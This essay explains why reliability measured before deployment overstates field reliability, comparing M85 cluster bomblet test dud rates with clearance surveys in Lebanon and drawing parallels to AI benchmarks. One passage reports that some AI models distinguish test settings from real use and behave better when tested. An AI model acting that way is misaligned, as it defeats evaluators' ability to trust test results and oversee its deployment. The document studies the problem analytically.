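# Why reliability measured before deployment overstates reliability in the field

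## What does it mean to measure reliability before and after deployment?

The M85 is a bomblet, one of several dozen small explosives that a single artillery shell scatters over a target. In Norwegian test firings in 2006, about 1% of M85s failed to explode. Israeli forces fired the same type in southern Lebanon that summer, and King, Dullum and Østern (2007) estimated in *M85* that around 10% of those failed.

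Products that pass their tests often perform worse in use, and AI systems are a current example. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", in which the tests that developers run before releasing a model often fail to predict how it behaves afterwards. Part of the difficulty is that two correct reliability figures for the same unchanged system can differ several-fold.

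### Reliability belongs to a system and its conditions

Reliability is the share of uses in which a system does what it should under stated conditions. The failure rate is one minus reliability. *Munitions System Reliability* (Kenneth Israel, 2005) expresses reliability as successful uses divided by total uses, where one use is one munition fired or dropped. The report comes from a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon.

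A reliability figure depends on the conditions of use, even for software, which does not wear out. A simple program with a fault fails on the same input every time, but its reliability is still a probability. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the standard explanation, which is that nobody knows every input that triggers a fault or which inputs will arrive in the field, meaning real use after release. Two people who run identical copies of a program can therefore see quite different failure rates. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each surfaced, on average, once in about 5,000 years of running. Fixing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that surfaces every five years prevents 0.2.

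Similarly, a self-driving system that has proved reliable in certain places, weather and traffic has a record only for those conditions. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats that limit as part of the reliability claim, not a qualification to add later.

### The mix of conditions

The mix of conditions is how often each kind of situation occurs, in a test or in the field. (Software engineers call it the operational profile.) Overall reliability is the sum, over all kinds of situation, of how often each occurs times the success rate in it:

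R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each w is the share of uses in one kind of situation, each r is the success rate there, and the shares add up to 1. For example, a system might succeed in 99% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Reliability | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 90% | 10% | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| Field | 50% | 50% | 89.5% | 10.5% |

The test figure is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.971, and the field figure is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.895. Failures become more than three and a half times as common even though the system hasn't changed. With only two kinds of case, the drop equals the shift in the mix (40 percentage points) times the difference between the two success rates (19 points), or 7.6 points, so there would be no drop if the system did equally well on both kinds.

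Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, ran this exercise on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered 90.9% of the questions correctly on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. Those scores imply a reliability of about 87% if nine in ten questions come from the easier test, and about 59% if nine in ten come from the harder one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, scored 90% and 84% on the same tests, so the same change in the mix of questions lowers its implied reliability only from about 89% to 85%.

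Even the ranking of models can depend on the mix of questions. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, scored 89% on the easier test and 82% on the harder one. It scores lower than GPT-4o on the easier test alone, but higher once more than about 7% of the questions come from the harder test. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues chose their mixes for illustration, so none of these numbers measures the reliability real users would have experienced.

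Small changes of routine can also lower the reliability of machines that act in the physical world. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through an example with four kinds of situation, in which a machine succeeds 98%, 95%, 86% and 94% of the time. Overall success falls from 96.2% to 94.25% when those rates stay the same but the mix of situations changes, as it might when an operator extends a route or the season changes. An operator who monitors only sensor readings may not notice the change.

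Repeating the same tasks measures the score on those tasks more precisely, but "more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix" (*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, 2026). Trial users may not correct the mix either, because they may give the system different tasks from those the general public will give it after launch (*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, 2026). If a kind of situation never came up in the test, its success rate is unknown, and recalculating with the formula cannot supply it.

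### Chains of parts

A cluster munition is a container, such as a shell, rocket or bomb, that opens in the air and scatters many submunitions, or bomblets. The shells that carried the M85 in Lebanon held 49 each. The gun crew sets a time fuze in the nose so that the shell opens 400 to 600 metres above the ground. A small charge then pushes the bomblets out of the back, and the shell's spin throws most of them outwards. A ribbon on each bomblet unfurls, and its drag turns the bomblet nose-down and unscrews a striker. That frees a slide, which the spin carries across until the detonator sits under the striker, arming the bomblet.

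On impact, the striker falls onto the detonator. If the bomblet doesn't explode, a self-destruct mechanism should set off the same detonator a few seconds later. The mechanism here is a slow-burning delay lit by the arming process, so a bomblet that never armed cannot destroy itself. If the detonator is dead, neither the striker nor the delay can make the bomblet explode. A dud is a bomblet that has not exploded as intended and remains on or in the ground. A submunition's failure rate is its dud rate, the number of duds divided by the number of bomblets released.

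So several things have to go right in turn, and for such a chain the success rates multiply. Kenneth Israel's task force wrote the rule as

reliability of the whole = platform × dispenser × munition

The platform is the gun or aircraft, the dispenser is the shell or canister, and the munition here is the bomblet. If each of the three parts works 99% of the time, the whole works about 97% of the time, and if each works 95% of the time, the whole works about 86% of the time. Strictly, each part's rate should count only the cases in which the parts before it worked. Multiplying rates from separate tests gives the wrong answer if a single cause, such as a careless crew, tends to make several parts fail together.

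Testing one part overstates the reliability of the whole, because the whole's reliability is a product of factors that can't exceed 1, so it can't exceed the smallest of them. King and colleagues left shells that failed to open properly out of their dud rates because they wanted to measure the bomblet itself. That was reasonable for their purpose, but such a choice can make a large difference. At one site in Lebanon, the only shell that opened normally left 12% of its bomblets as duds, while all four shells that landed there left 25% overall, which is the rate that matters to people working that land.

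### How armies count failures

Factories build munitions in batches called lots. In lot acceptance testing, testers fire a sample from each lot, and the army takes the lot into its inventory if the sample meets the requirement. In stockpile surveillance, testers later take representative munitions out of storage and check whether age or storage conditions have degraded them. The Defense Science Board task force considered both kinds of test accurate for the times and conditions in which they were done. Reliability is also simple to calculate on a test range, because the testers know how many bomblets they fired.

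After a war, the people clearing the ground usually do not have that number. The task force found in 2005 that the United States had no system for determining how often its munitions failed in combat. Instead, there are clearance surveys, which systematically search a struck area and record every dud and munition part found. In Lebanon, the searchers checked the surface by eye and with instruments, then searched below ground to a depth of 20 centimetres. King and colleagues used the number of duds as the numerator of the failure rate. For the denominator, they estimated how many bomblets had landed from empty shells, base parts and impact craters. The remains of three shells, for example, meant 147 bomblets. They gave no rate where the remains did not show how many shells had landed.

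A survey of this kind tends to overstate the dud rate because teams go where someone has reported duds, so a strike that left none is never recorded. Two years before the Lebanon survey, the task force was harsher about the outside figures then in circulation and called their methods unscientific, although it had no combat figures of its own for comparison.

### What AI developers measure

A pre-deployment evaluation is any test of an AI system before its release. Many use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that developers can compare systems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards institute, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

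A benchmark score and a reliability figure measure different things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), also written for NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy". According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, benchmark accuracy covers a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy covers a broader population of similar ones. Even that broader population may not resemble the questions users ask.

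Not all benchmarks aim to estimate reliability. Zhao draws a comparison with learning to drive, where an instructor repeats difficult manoeuvres to find weaknesses, while an examiner tries to see something closer to ordinary driving. Benchmarks full of hard problems are more like the lesson than the exam, and they can make a system look less reliable than it is in use. If 90% of the test cases in the table above had been hard, measured reliability would have been 81.9%, below the field figure.

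Failure is also harder to recognise than a dud. Zhao's example is a customer-service chatbot that handles billing disputes. One use might mean a single reply or the whole dispute, and passing the customer to a human might count as a failure or as the right thing to do. Each choice gives a different reliability for the same conversations. Field records are also incomplete, because privacy limits what a company can keep and only some users give feedback.

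The product rule also applies to agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot repair mistakes finishes a 20-step task about 82% of the time. Real agents sometimes catch their own errors and sometimes build on them. Similar arithmetic applies to a run of separate tasks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without failure. If the tasks are independent, a user has a 56% chance of 20 successful tasks in a row at the table's test reliability of 97.1%, and an 11% chance at the field reliability of 89.5%.

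Some researchers define reliability more broadly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, partly because an average success rate cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. The average carries over to a new mix of tasks if failures are random across all tasks, but not if they are concentrated in one kind of task.

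### Four ways a test figure can exceed the field figure

The most obvious reason tests before deployment overstate reliability is that they give easy situations more weight than they have in the field, or leave out hard ones.

Narrower counting changes what counts as a failure but not the test itself. King and colleagues give a made-up case in which testers fire 5,000 bomblets and find 350 duds, a dud rate of 7%. If the testers count only the 35 duds whose fuzes had fully armed, they can report a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.7%, even though all 350 duds are still on the ground.

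Selective reporting distorts reliability figures through the choice of which results to publish or combine, even if the tests and the counting are sound. Britain's defence ministry had a failure rate of 2.3% from one trial of the M85 and 0.74% from acceptance tests. It pooled them and gave campaigners a figure of 1.9%. Independent verification, a check by a party that did not make the system and does not gain from the result, can expose both selective reporting and narrow counting if the checker sees all the data.

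The remaining cause is that some systems behave differently during a test. Some AI models can do this, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. A model may then succeed more often in the test than in the field, even in the same kind of situation. Matching the test's mix of conditions to the field's does not correct for this, because the test never sampled the behaviour that users will meet.

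## How far did cluster munitions fall short of their test results?

The M85 has an unusually open record. Norway published the results of its test firings, and King and colleagues searched areas of southern Lebanon that had been struck, in the year after the war. By these figures, the M85 failed about ten times as often in the field as in the largest test, and nearly five times as often as in the worst one. Evidence on other cluster munitions also suggests that they failed more often in the field than in tests, but it is much weaker.

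### What armies expected of the M85

Israel Military Industries developed the M85 because older American bomblets failed so often, and added a self-destruct mechanism to destroy bomblets that did not explode on impact. Manufacturers and armies commonly said that fewer than 1% would fail. When the British Army fired M85s in Iraq in 2003, its commanders assumed a failure rate of 0.74%. In July 2004 Norway told other governments that it accepted no more than 1% duds from any type of bomblet, whatever the climate or terrain.

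These numbers mattered in 2007, when governments were working on a treaty to ban cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians. Some governments wanted to exempt bomblets that had a self-destruct mechanism or failed less than 1% of the time. The M85 was the standard example of such a bomblet, and the only one that anyone had documented in combat.

The first hint that M85s failed more often in combat than in tests came from Iraq, where British guns fired 102,802 of them in 2,098 shells, mostly around Basra. At a dud rate of 0.74%, they would have left about 760 duds, or roughly one for every three shells. Knut Furunes, a military bomb-disposal expert who surveyed the area, told King and colleagues that he normally found two or three per shell and sometimes four. At that rate, some 4,000 to 8,000 duds would have remained in southern Iraq, or 4% to 8% of the M85s fired. But nobody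 had recorded the clearance systematically, so the estimate relies on Furunes's memory, and he could easily have overlooked shells that left no duds.

### The test firings

In the autumn of 2005 the British Army tested its M85s in Norway, and 2.3% failed. In tests of Norway's own M85s, 2.04% failed. Both figures were above the limit Norway had announced a year earlier, and when the press reported them, the defence minister ordered a larger trial.

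In 2006 the Norwegian army fired 192 shells, holding 9,408 M85 bomblets, onto a sand and gravel range in the mountains at Hjerkinn. Acoustic and optical sensors recorded the time and place of each detonation, and soldiers searched for duds. They found 104, a failure rate of 1.11%. If each bomblet counts as a separate trial, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9% to 1.3%.

Even this test did not support the claim of a failure rate of "less than 1%". King and colleagues calculated that a tester who drops 10,000 bomblets can claim a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence only if no more than 83 fail. Norway extended a moratorium on its remaining cluster munitions.

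Published failure rates from tests of the M85 ranged from 0.74% to 2.3%, a factor of three, before anyone had measured its failure rate in a war. Tests of Norway's own stock gave 2.04% on one occasion and 1.11% on another. Any estimate of how far the M85 fell short in the field therefore needs to specify which test result is used for comparison.

### Counting the shells in Lebanon

By October 2007 the Mine Action Coordination Centre, which directed clearance in southern Lebanon, had recorded 943 places hit by cluster munitions. Israeli press reports suggested that Israel had fired about four million bomblets, and the centre thought that 25% of them had failed. Most were older American types without a self-destruct mechanism, so the 25% figure is weak evidence of how often the M85 failed.

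Israel had also fired a bomblet that looks almost the same as the M85 and differs only in its fuze, which has no self-destruct mechanism. Clearance teams had been calling both of them M85s. King and colleagues identified 107 places where one or the other had landed. They used photographs of the bomblets to confirm 19 of these as M85 sites, and studied six of the 19 in detail. A specially trained team searched four of the six completely, above and below ground.

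The team reconstructed each strike from its debris to work out how many bomblets had landed. A shell's base drops off just before the bomblets come out, and lands among or behind them. The empty casing lands further ahead, often leaving a distinct crater, so the positions of the base and casing show the direction of fire. The base also shows how many bomblets the shell held. Shells with a gas generator in the base, which extends their range, carried 49 M85s, while shells with a plain hollow base carried 63. The team found only gas-generator bases at M85 sites, so it counted 49 bomblets for each shell.

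A year after the fighting, many casings still lay where they had fallen because people were afraid to enter the contaminated fields. Ribbons, packing material and detonation holes helped distinguish one strike from another, as did goat herders and landowners, some of whom had marked duds with piles of stones.

Three sites had enough debris for a firm rate.

| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Dud rate |
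|---|---|---|---|---|
| 804 | 4 at most | 196 | 19 | 9.7% |
| 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.6% |
| 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |
| Total | 8 | 392 | 42 | 10.7% |

At site 804, an area of stony ground near the village of Aytarun, the team found seven duds. The Lebanese army had already destroyed eleven others at positions the team could establish, and another had exploded and killed a goat. The team left out three more that the army said it had cleared, because it could not verify them. The site had four shell bases, but one probably came from a shell whose bomblets fell further east. If only three shells hit the site, its dud rate was 12.9%. At site 805, one of the 17 duds may have come from another shell that buried itself unopened. Without that dud, the site's rate is 10.9%.

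At Site 601 Alpha, the dud rate doubles to 25% if all four shells count. The table omits three of them, which hit the ground unopened or opened far too low, one at only about ten metres. Those three left 43 duds out of 147 bomblets. Including these bomblets raises the combined rate for the three sites from 10.7% to 15.8%.

### How precise is the 10%?

At the 2006 test rate, 392 bomblets would leave four or five duds, and at the British test's rate of 2.3% they would leave nine. The searchers counted 42, a failure rate of 10.7%. If the bomblets failed independently of each other, the 95% interval around that rate would run from about 8% to 14%.

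That interval is too narrow, because bomblets from one shell share many possible causes of failure. They leave the shell at the same height and spin, depend on the same time fuze set by the same crew, and usually land on similar ground. A problem with any of these can produce several duds at once. The effective sample size is therefore in some ways closer to the number of shells, eight, than to the number of bomblets, 392.

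Statisticians allow for such grouping by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of bomblets in a shell and ρ describes how alike their outcomes are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they all work or fail together. Eight shells are too few to estimate ρ well, but if it were 0.05, for illustration, the divisor would be 1 + 48 × 0.05 = 3.4. The 392 bomblets would then provide about as much information as 115 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 6% and 18%. Even the bottom of that interval is more than twice the worst test result.

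Only 9 of the 104 duds in the 2006 test had fully armed, whereas in Lebanon about half of the duds from shells that opened normally had. As a share of all bomblets, unarmed duds rose from 1% in the test to roughly 5% in Lebanon, while fully armed duds rose about fiftyfold, from 0.1% to roughly 5%. In each fully armed dud, both the impact fuze and the self-destruct mechanism had failed.

### Objections to the survey

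King and colleagues acknowledge the survey's bias towards places with reported duds, and its size can be estimated. If each bomblet has an independent 1% chance of failing, a single shell has a 61% chance of leaving no duds. A survey that misses all those shells would measure a dud rate of about 2.6%. If shells are fired in strikes of three and the survey misses only the strikes that leave no duds, it would measure 1.3%. So under these assumptions, the bias is too small to make a 1% failure rate appear to be 10%.

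The distortion could be larger if failures were concentrated in a few bad shells, since the survey would then consist mostly of bad shells. The coordination centre assigned sites for clearance by location and whom they endangered, not by the number of duds, which makes a larger distortion less likely. Still, the 10% describes the strikes that the team examined. King and colleagues did not set out to find an average for all the M85s fired into Lebanon, so their figure should not be used as one.

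Another objection is that the survey may have missed some shells, since by late 2007 Israel had not released data on where it had fired or how many it had used. For 42 duds to represent a failure rate of 1.11%, they would have to have come from about 77 shells, and for a rate of 2.3%, from 37. The team counted eight. Each shell leaves a heavy casing and a base, so it seems unlikely that searchers with metal detectors missed dozens of them, even if villagers or other clearance teams had carried some debris away.

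The same reasoning helps with the three sites where the debris was too incomplete for a rate:

- At site 622, about 20 duds lay within a square 50 metres across. At a 1% failure rate, that would have taken some 40 shells aimed at one point.
- At site 808, a disposal team removed 26 duds in two days, which would have taken more than 50 shells.
- At site 601 Beta, six duds would have taken 12 shells on less than a hectare, and the debris there suggested no more than two.

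Such bombardments would have left obvious traces, and King and colleagues found none. This is a good argument against a dud rate of 1%, but it doesn't show that the rate was 10%. At a 5% rate, only about eight shells would have left the 20 duds at site 622, which is much easier to believe.

One estimate overlaps with the test results. Mines Advisory Group, a British clearance charity, put the failure rate at a site near Kfar Seer at between 1.5% and 3%. This is probably too low, because it came from a brief call-out to deal with known duds, and the charity was sure that the full search it recommended would find more. Still, the 10% figure comes from only a few sites, and some M85 strikes may have had much lower failure rates than the three in the table.

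Kenneth Israel's task force called outside estimates unscientific before the Lebanon survey was done, and its criticism better fits the recollections from Iraq. The task force also warned that a few duds in a populated place can make a weapon seem unreliable whatever its actual failure rate, while large numbers in empty country go unnoticed. That is a fair point about any estimate based on duds alone. The Lebanon survey avoids this problem by also estimating how many bomblets landed. The task force also thought that failures in combat seemed to come from operational factors that the military's tests did not assess.

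Finally, Norway and Israel fired different batches. The M85s used in Lebanon were made in 1990, six or seven years earlier than those in the 2006 test. King and colleagues thought so small a difference would hardly matter in well-kept ammunition, but they had no test of the Israeli stock to confirm this. Age and manufacture might explain some of the gap. The factor of ten is therefore uncertain, but it is hard to avoid concluding that the failure rate in the field was several times the rate in testing.

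### Other American and Russian munitions

No comparable survey supports the figures usually quoted for American cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against these weapons, tabulated the failure rates the Pentagon reported to Congress. Most were between 2% and 6%, and the lowest was 0.8%, for a bomb that carries only ten submunitions, each with its own target sensor. The Pentagon said it had no reliable figure for three older Army shells. Human Rights Watch added that the Pentagon and others had earlier cited higher rates for many of the same weapons.

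Human Rights Watch calculated that even at the low dud rates reported, the whole American inventory would leave more than 27 million duds. Most would come from rockets that carry 644 bomblets each and artillery shells that carry 88.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024) notes that some manufacturers claim failure rates of 2% to 5%, while clearance specialists have frequently reported rates of 10% to 30%. The reported rates are 2 to 15 times the claimed rates, depending on which ends of the two ranges one compares.

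Neither range is specific to one munition, so the contrast is not a before-and-after measurement like the one for the M85. The Congressional Research Service took both ranges from a 2006 paper by the researcher Mark Hiznay, so the contrast is also older than it looks. The clearance figures probably share the Lebanon survey's sampling bias, and estimates from outside the military can be very imprecise. The Congressional Research Service's briefing also repeats a press report that more than 70% of Israel's cluster weapons failed in 2006, nearly three times the coordination centre's estimate.

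### The shells sent to Ukraine

In July 2023 the United States agreed to send Ukraine cluster shells, mainly the M864, which holds 72 small grenades. The Pentagon said that no more than 2.35% of the grenades would fail. Colin Kahl, its head of policy, said the figure came from five tests between 1998 and 2020. Other published failure rates for the shell or its grenades are much higher.

| Basis of the figure | Dud rate | Duds per shell |
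|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, 2023 | 2.35% or less | 1.7 or fewer |
| Pentagon report to Congress, in Human Rights Watch's table | 3% | 2.2 |
| Pentagon's last public estimate before 2023 | 6% | 4.3 |
| Pentagon statements on the older grenades | 14% or more | 10 or more |
| Norwegian People's Aid, from clearance work | at least 20% | 14 or more |

The 6% comes from the Sun Journal, an American newspaper, which reported that the estimate was more than 20 years old. The 14% comes from the Oman Observer's *Cluster weapons U.S. is Sending Ukraine often fail to detonate* (2023). It reported that the M864 flies further than the shells American forces fired in the 1991 Gulf War but contains the same grenades, which fail at least 14% of the time according to the Pentagon's own statements. It also reported that the grenades had failed in combat at seven times the 2.35% rate, which would be about 16%.

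These figures may not all describe the same shells. A Pentagon spokesman said that officials were "carefully selecting" shells with a dud rate of 2.35% or below, so the Pentagon's number may apply to the best batches and the 14% to the type as a whole. Some arms-control experts told the Sun Journal that the 2.35% probably referred to old shells with newer fuzes. If so, the combat record of the original grenades would be a poor guide to how these shells perform. Nobody outside the government could check, because details of the tests were "not releasable", according to a defence official, including where and when they were held and whether they involved firing real shells or only simulations.

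In *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, Norwegian People's Aid called the 2.35% figure simply wrong and estimated a dud rate of at least 20%. The organisation clears mines and bomblets in several countries and was one of the three behind the M85 survey. It based its estimate on decades of clearance records, but its statement gives no counts of duds or shells, so the estimate is harder to assess than the M85 figure.

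Its comparison with the M85 is more persuasive. Norwegian People's Aid identified the grenades in the M864 as the M42 and M46, older relatives of the M85 that have no self-destruct mechanism. The M85 was a more advanced design, and professional crews fired it onto mostly hard ground in good weather, yet about 10% failed at the surveyed sites. An older, simpler grenade would probably not fail only a quarter as often in Ukraine. The 2.35% figure is therefore doubtful as a forecast of the failure rate in the field, although the comparison cannot establish whether the true rate is nearer 6% or 20%.

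Congress had barred transfers of cluster munitions with a dud rate above 1%, and even the Pentagon's figure exceeded that limit, so the dispute had little bearing on the legal question. President Biden used a separate power to provide aid regardless of such restrictions.

The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and National Security Advisor* (2023) put the failure rate of Russian cluster munitions at between 30% and 40%, more than ten times the 2.35% measured in tests of the American shells. The comparison means little unless the Russian figure comes from a similar test.

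Casualty figures also cannot establish how often bomblets fail in the field. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reported a rise in civilian deaths and injuries from these weapons. More attacks, or attacks on more crowded places, could cause such a rise without any change in the failure rate.

Ukraine promised to record where it fired the American shells and to report to its partners on their use. If those records also include the number of shells fired, clearance surveyors could divide the number of duds they find by the number of bomblets fired. In Lebanon, King and colleagues had to infer that number from scrap metal.

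## Which test conditions made the munitions look more reliable?

Two features of the 2006 Norwegian trial made the M85 look more reliable. The range had firm, bare ground, on which impact fuzes work well, so the trial hardly tested the self-destruct mechanism. The Norwegian guns also could not fire the most powerful charge some other armies use, and stronger charges seem to produce more duds. But the ground in Lebanon was mostly hard too, so soft ground cannot explain most of the gap between about 1% duds in the trial and about 10% in the field.

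### Armed and unarmed duds

An M85 bomblet arms in the air, when a slide moves its detonator under the striker. King and colleagues counted at least 20 possible causes of failure in the arming sequence, such as the ribbon staying folded, tearing off or tangling with another bomblet. If the sequence stops at any point, the bomblet becomes an unarmed dud, however hard the ground is, and its self-destruct mechanism cannot detonate it. Dullum and Justen (2009), in *On the retention and acquisition of cluster munitions*, describe this dependence on arming as a general problem with self-destruct mechanisms.

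Much of the damage happens as the bomblets leave the shell. They travel in stacks, with the fuze of each one inside the hollow end of the next. If spin throws a bomblet outwards before it is clear of its neighbour, the two scrape together, which can crimp the slot that the slide moves through. The slide weighs only 4.5 grams, too little to force its way out. Bomblets also collide in flight, and some explode too early and hit others with fragments. In the Norwegian tests, one or two bomblets per shell typically exploded in the air, and in one case ten did.

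In an armed dud, both the impact fuze and the backup have failed. This can happen when the detonator they share is dead, or when the impact is too weak to set off the fuze and the backup's burning delay then goes out too soon.

### The range at Hjerkinn

The Norwegian testers fired at a nearly flat field of sand and gravel measuring 400 by 600 metres. Dullum (2008), in *Cluster weapons*, explains that impact fuzes work well on firm, flat, bare ground, whereas grass, bushes, mud and snow cushion the impact. Some bomblets of the same general type as the M85 have failed more than half the time in snow. Kenneth Israel's task force found that the Pentagon also normally tested its stockpile in ideal conditions, "such as on desert hardpan soil".

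The field at Hjerkinn had no vegetation. In 1999 Norwegian testers planted spruce trees there, found no bomblets caught in them, and concluded that vegetation did not affect the failure rate. In Lebanon, however, olive trees caught a large number of bomblets. Olive foliage is very different from spruce, so the 1999 test provided little evidence about how bomblets would perform in orchards.

The height at which the shell opens also matters. Below about 200 metres, the bomblets land faster and at a greater slant, and above about 700 metres, the self-destruct mechanism goes off before they land. A small error in range can become a large error in height on a steep slope, which is much less likely on a flat field. Crews on a test range also have time to plan and check their work. In combat they may be tired and hurried, and may handle shells roughly or set the fuze wrongly.

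The bomblets in the trial were eight or nine years old and came from Norway's stockpile. Leon Springer, who directed the US Army's fuze management office, pointed out that burning delays like the M85's are notoriously sensitive to age and environment. This delay, which serves as the backup, may therefore deteriorate sooner than the bomblet's mechanical parts.

Temperature is another condition that tests often leave out. *Operation Desert Storm* (1993), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reported that the US Army ran acceptance tests on artillery shells only at mild temperatures. The Army did heat some rockets carrying the M77, an older American bomblet, to 60°C and cool others to −32°C before firing them. Dud rates for the batches available for the 1991 Gulf War ranged from 2% to 23%, and the 23% came from cooled rockets. Cold was not the only problem, since some other batches had dud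 rates as high as 25% at normal temperatures.

The Norwegian testers paused their trial for one day when the wind rose above 20 knots, because its noise interfered with the microphones that recorded the explosions. The pause also kept strong wind, which may itself cause duds, out of the results. GAO reported that about a fifth of the M77 duds that testers analysed had failed because they struck the surface at the wrong angle, and Army engineers thought gusts and uneven ground were two of the reasons.

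### The propellant charge

Norwegian crews load propellant in modules, and more modules give the shell a higher speed. In the 2006 trial they used four or five.

| Charge | Muzzle velocity | Bomblets | Duds | Dud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four modules | 636 m/s | 6,272 | 58 | 0.92% |
| Five modules | 791 m/s | 3,136 | 46 | 1.47% |
| Both | | 9,408 | 104 | 1.11% |

The published figure of 1.11% depends on the mix of charges, and two-thirds of the bomblets were fired at the lower one. The M85 met Norway's 1% limit at the lower charge but exceeded it by almost half at the higher charge.

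Spin probably explains the difference between the two charges. Grooves in the barrel make a faster shell spin faster, and the outward force on the bomblets grows with the square of the spin. The fifth module raised that force by about 55%. Some of the duds King and colleagues examined had crimped fuzes. In others, excessive spin seemed to have bent the tab that holds the spring of the slide's locking pin. If bomblets failed independently, chance would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time. Bomblets from the same shell tend to fail together, so the statistical evidence is weaker than that, but the damage supports the same explanation.

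The Norwegian guns could take at most five modules. Britain, Israel, Germany and Switzerland have guns with longer barrels, which can fire six and reach 930 metres a second. That would raise the outward force by about another 38%. If the dud rate kept rising in proportion to the force, it would reach about 2%, but two charges are too few to establish a trend, and the rise could be steeper. In the Norwegian tests, duds seemed to become more common once a shell was spinning faster than about 160 turns a second as it opened. King and colleagues estimated that a shell fired with six modules would be spinning at more than 200.

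They did not know which charge Israeli crews used in Lebanon. Armies commonly fire this type of long-range shell only with high charges, so the Israeli charge may well have been stronger than most of those in the trial.

### An almost untested backup

The sensors at Hjerkinn could distinguish explosions on impact from those caused by the self-destruct mechanism. Of the 9,408 bomblets, 95 never armed. Of the 9,313 that did, all but 35 exploded on impact. The self-destruct mechanism set off 26 of those 35 and failed in the other nine.

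The backup self-destruct mechanism failed about a quarter of the time, but this hardly affected the overall dud rate. Without any backup, the trial would have produced 130 duds instead of 104, a rate of 1.38% instead of 1.11%. With a perfect backup, the rate would have been 1.01%. The overall dud rate was therefore a poor measure of how well the backup worked.

On softer ground the backup would matter much more. The dud rate is

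D = u + (1 − u) × f × b

where u is the share of bomblets that fail to arm, f is the share of armed bomblets that fail on impact, and b is the share of those in which the backup fails too. In the trial, u was 1.01%, f was 0.38% and b was 26%.

Suppose, for illustration, that softer ground made 10% of armed bomblets fail to explode on impact. About 931 bomblets would then depend on the backup, which would fail in about 239 of them. Adding the same 95 unarmed duds would bring the total to about 334 duds. The same bomblet would then have a dud rate of 3.6%, more than three times as high as before.

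The backup's failure rate is very uncertain because it rests on only 35 cases. Nine of them failed, which gives a 95% interval of about 14% to 42%.

| Backup failure rate | Dud rate if 0.38% fail on impact (trial) | Dud rate if 10% fail on impact (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 14% | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| 26% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| 42% | 1.2% | 5.2% |
| 100% | 1.4% | 10.9% |

Earlier Norwegian tests also found that the backup worked only 70% to 80% of the time, which would put the dud rate on the softer ground between 3% and 4%. If half of the armed bomblets failed on impact, as might happen in deep snow, the dud rate would be about 14%.

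These projections may be too high. On hard ground the striker nearly always hits with enough force, so the few bomblets that fail may be unusually likely to have a dead detonator, which the backup cannot overcome. On soft ground most failures would come from a weak impact on a working detonator, and the backup might save more of them. If all nine failures in the trial were dead detonators and the delay never failed, soft ground would add almost no duds. That is unlikely, since a delay can also fail on its own, but the backup's performance on mud cannot be determined from the trial.

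### How much of the gap in Lebanon does this explain?

King and colleagues called the flat, hard range a particularly unrealistic part of the Norwegian test. This is a good reason to expect worse results in a war fought on mud or snow, but it poorly explains the results in Lebanon, because they described the conditions there as favourable to the M85.

| Condition | Norwegian trial | Lebanon sites with a firm dud rate |
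|---|---|---|
| Ground | Firm, nearly flat sand and gravel | Mostly stony or hard, with some farmland and one steep valley |
| Vegetation | None | Light, with olive trees at two of the three sites |
| Weather | No firing in strong wind | Good |
| Crews | On a test range | Professional, under fairly little stress |
| Age of bomblets | 8 to 9 years | About 16 years |
| Charge | Four or five modules | Unknown, probably high |

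At least 9.7% of the bomblets at site 804 failed, even though the soil was stony and hard. Crew errors may have contributed, but the worst errors should not have affected this figure because the survey excluded shells that failed to open or opened far too low.

The condition of the duds also suggests that soft ground was not the main cause. Unarmed duds rose from 1% of bomblets in the trial to roughly 5% in Lebanon, and soft soil cannot explain that rise because an M85 should arm before it reaches the ground.

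The ground probably explains few of the armed duds, which also made up roughly 5% of the bomblets there. If the backup failed as often as in the trial, about 22% of armed bomblets must have failed on impact to leave that many duds, nearly 60 times the share at Hjerkinn. Olive branches could have caused a few of these failures, but it is hard to believe that so many bomblets failed on mostly stony ground.

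It seems more likely that detonators or delays failed more often in Lebanon than in tests. King and colleagues found duds that appeared to have armed properly and struck hard, level ground, and thought a faulty detonator was the probable cause. In some, the delay had burned without setting off the bomblet. A poor batch or age could cause these faults, although King and colleagues doubted that age mattered much here.

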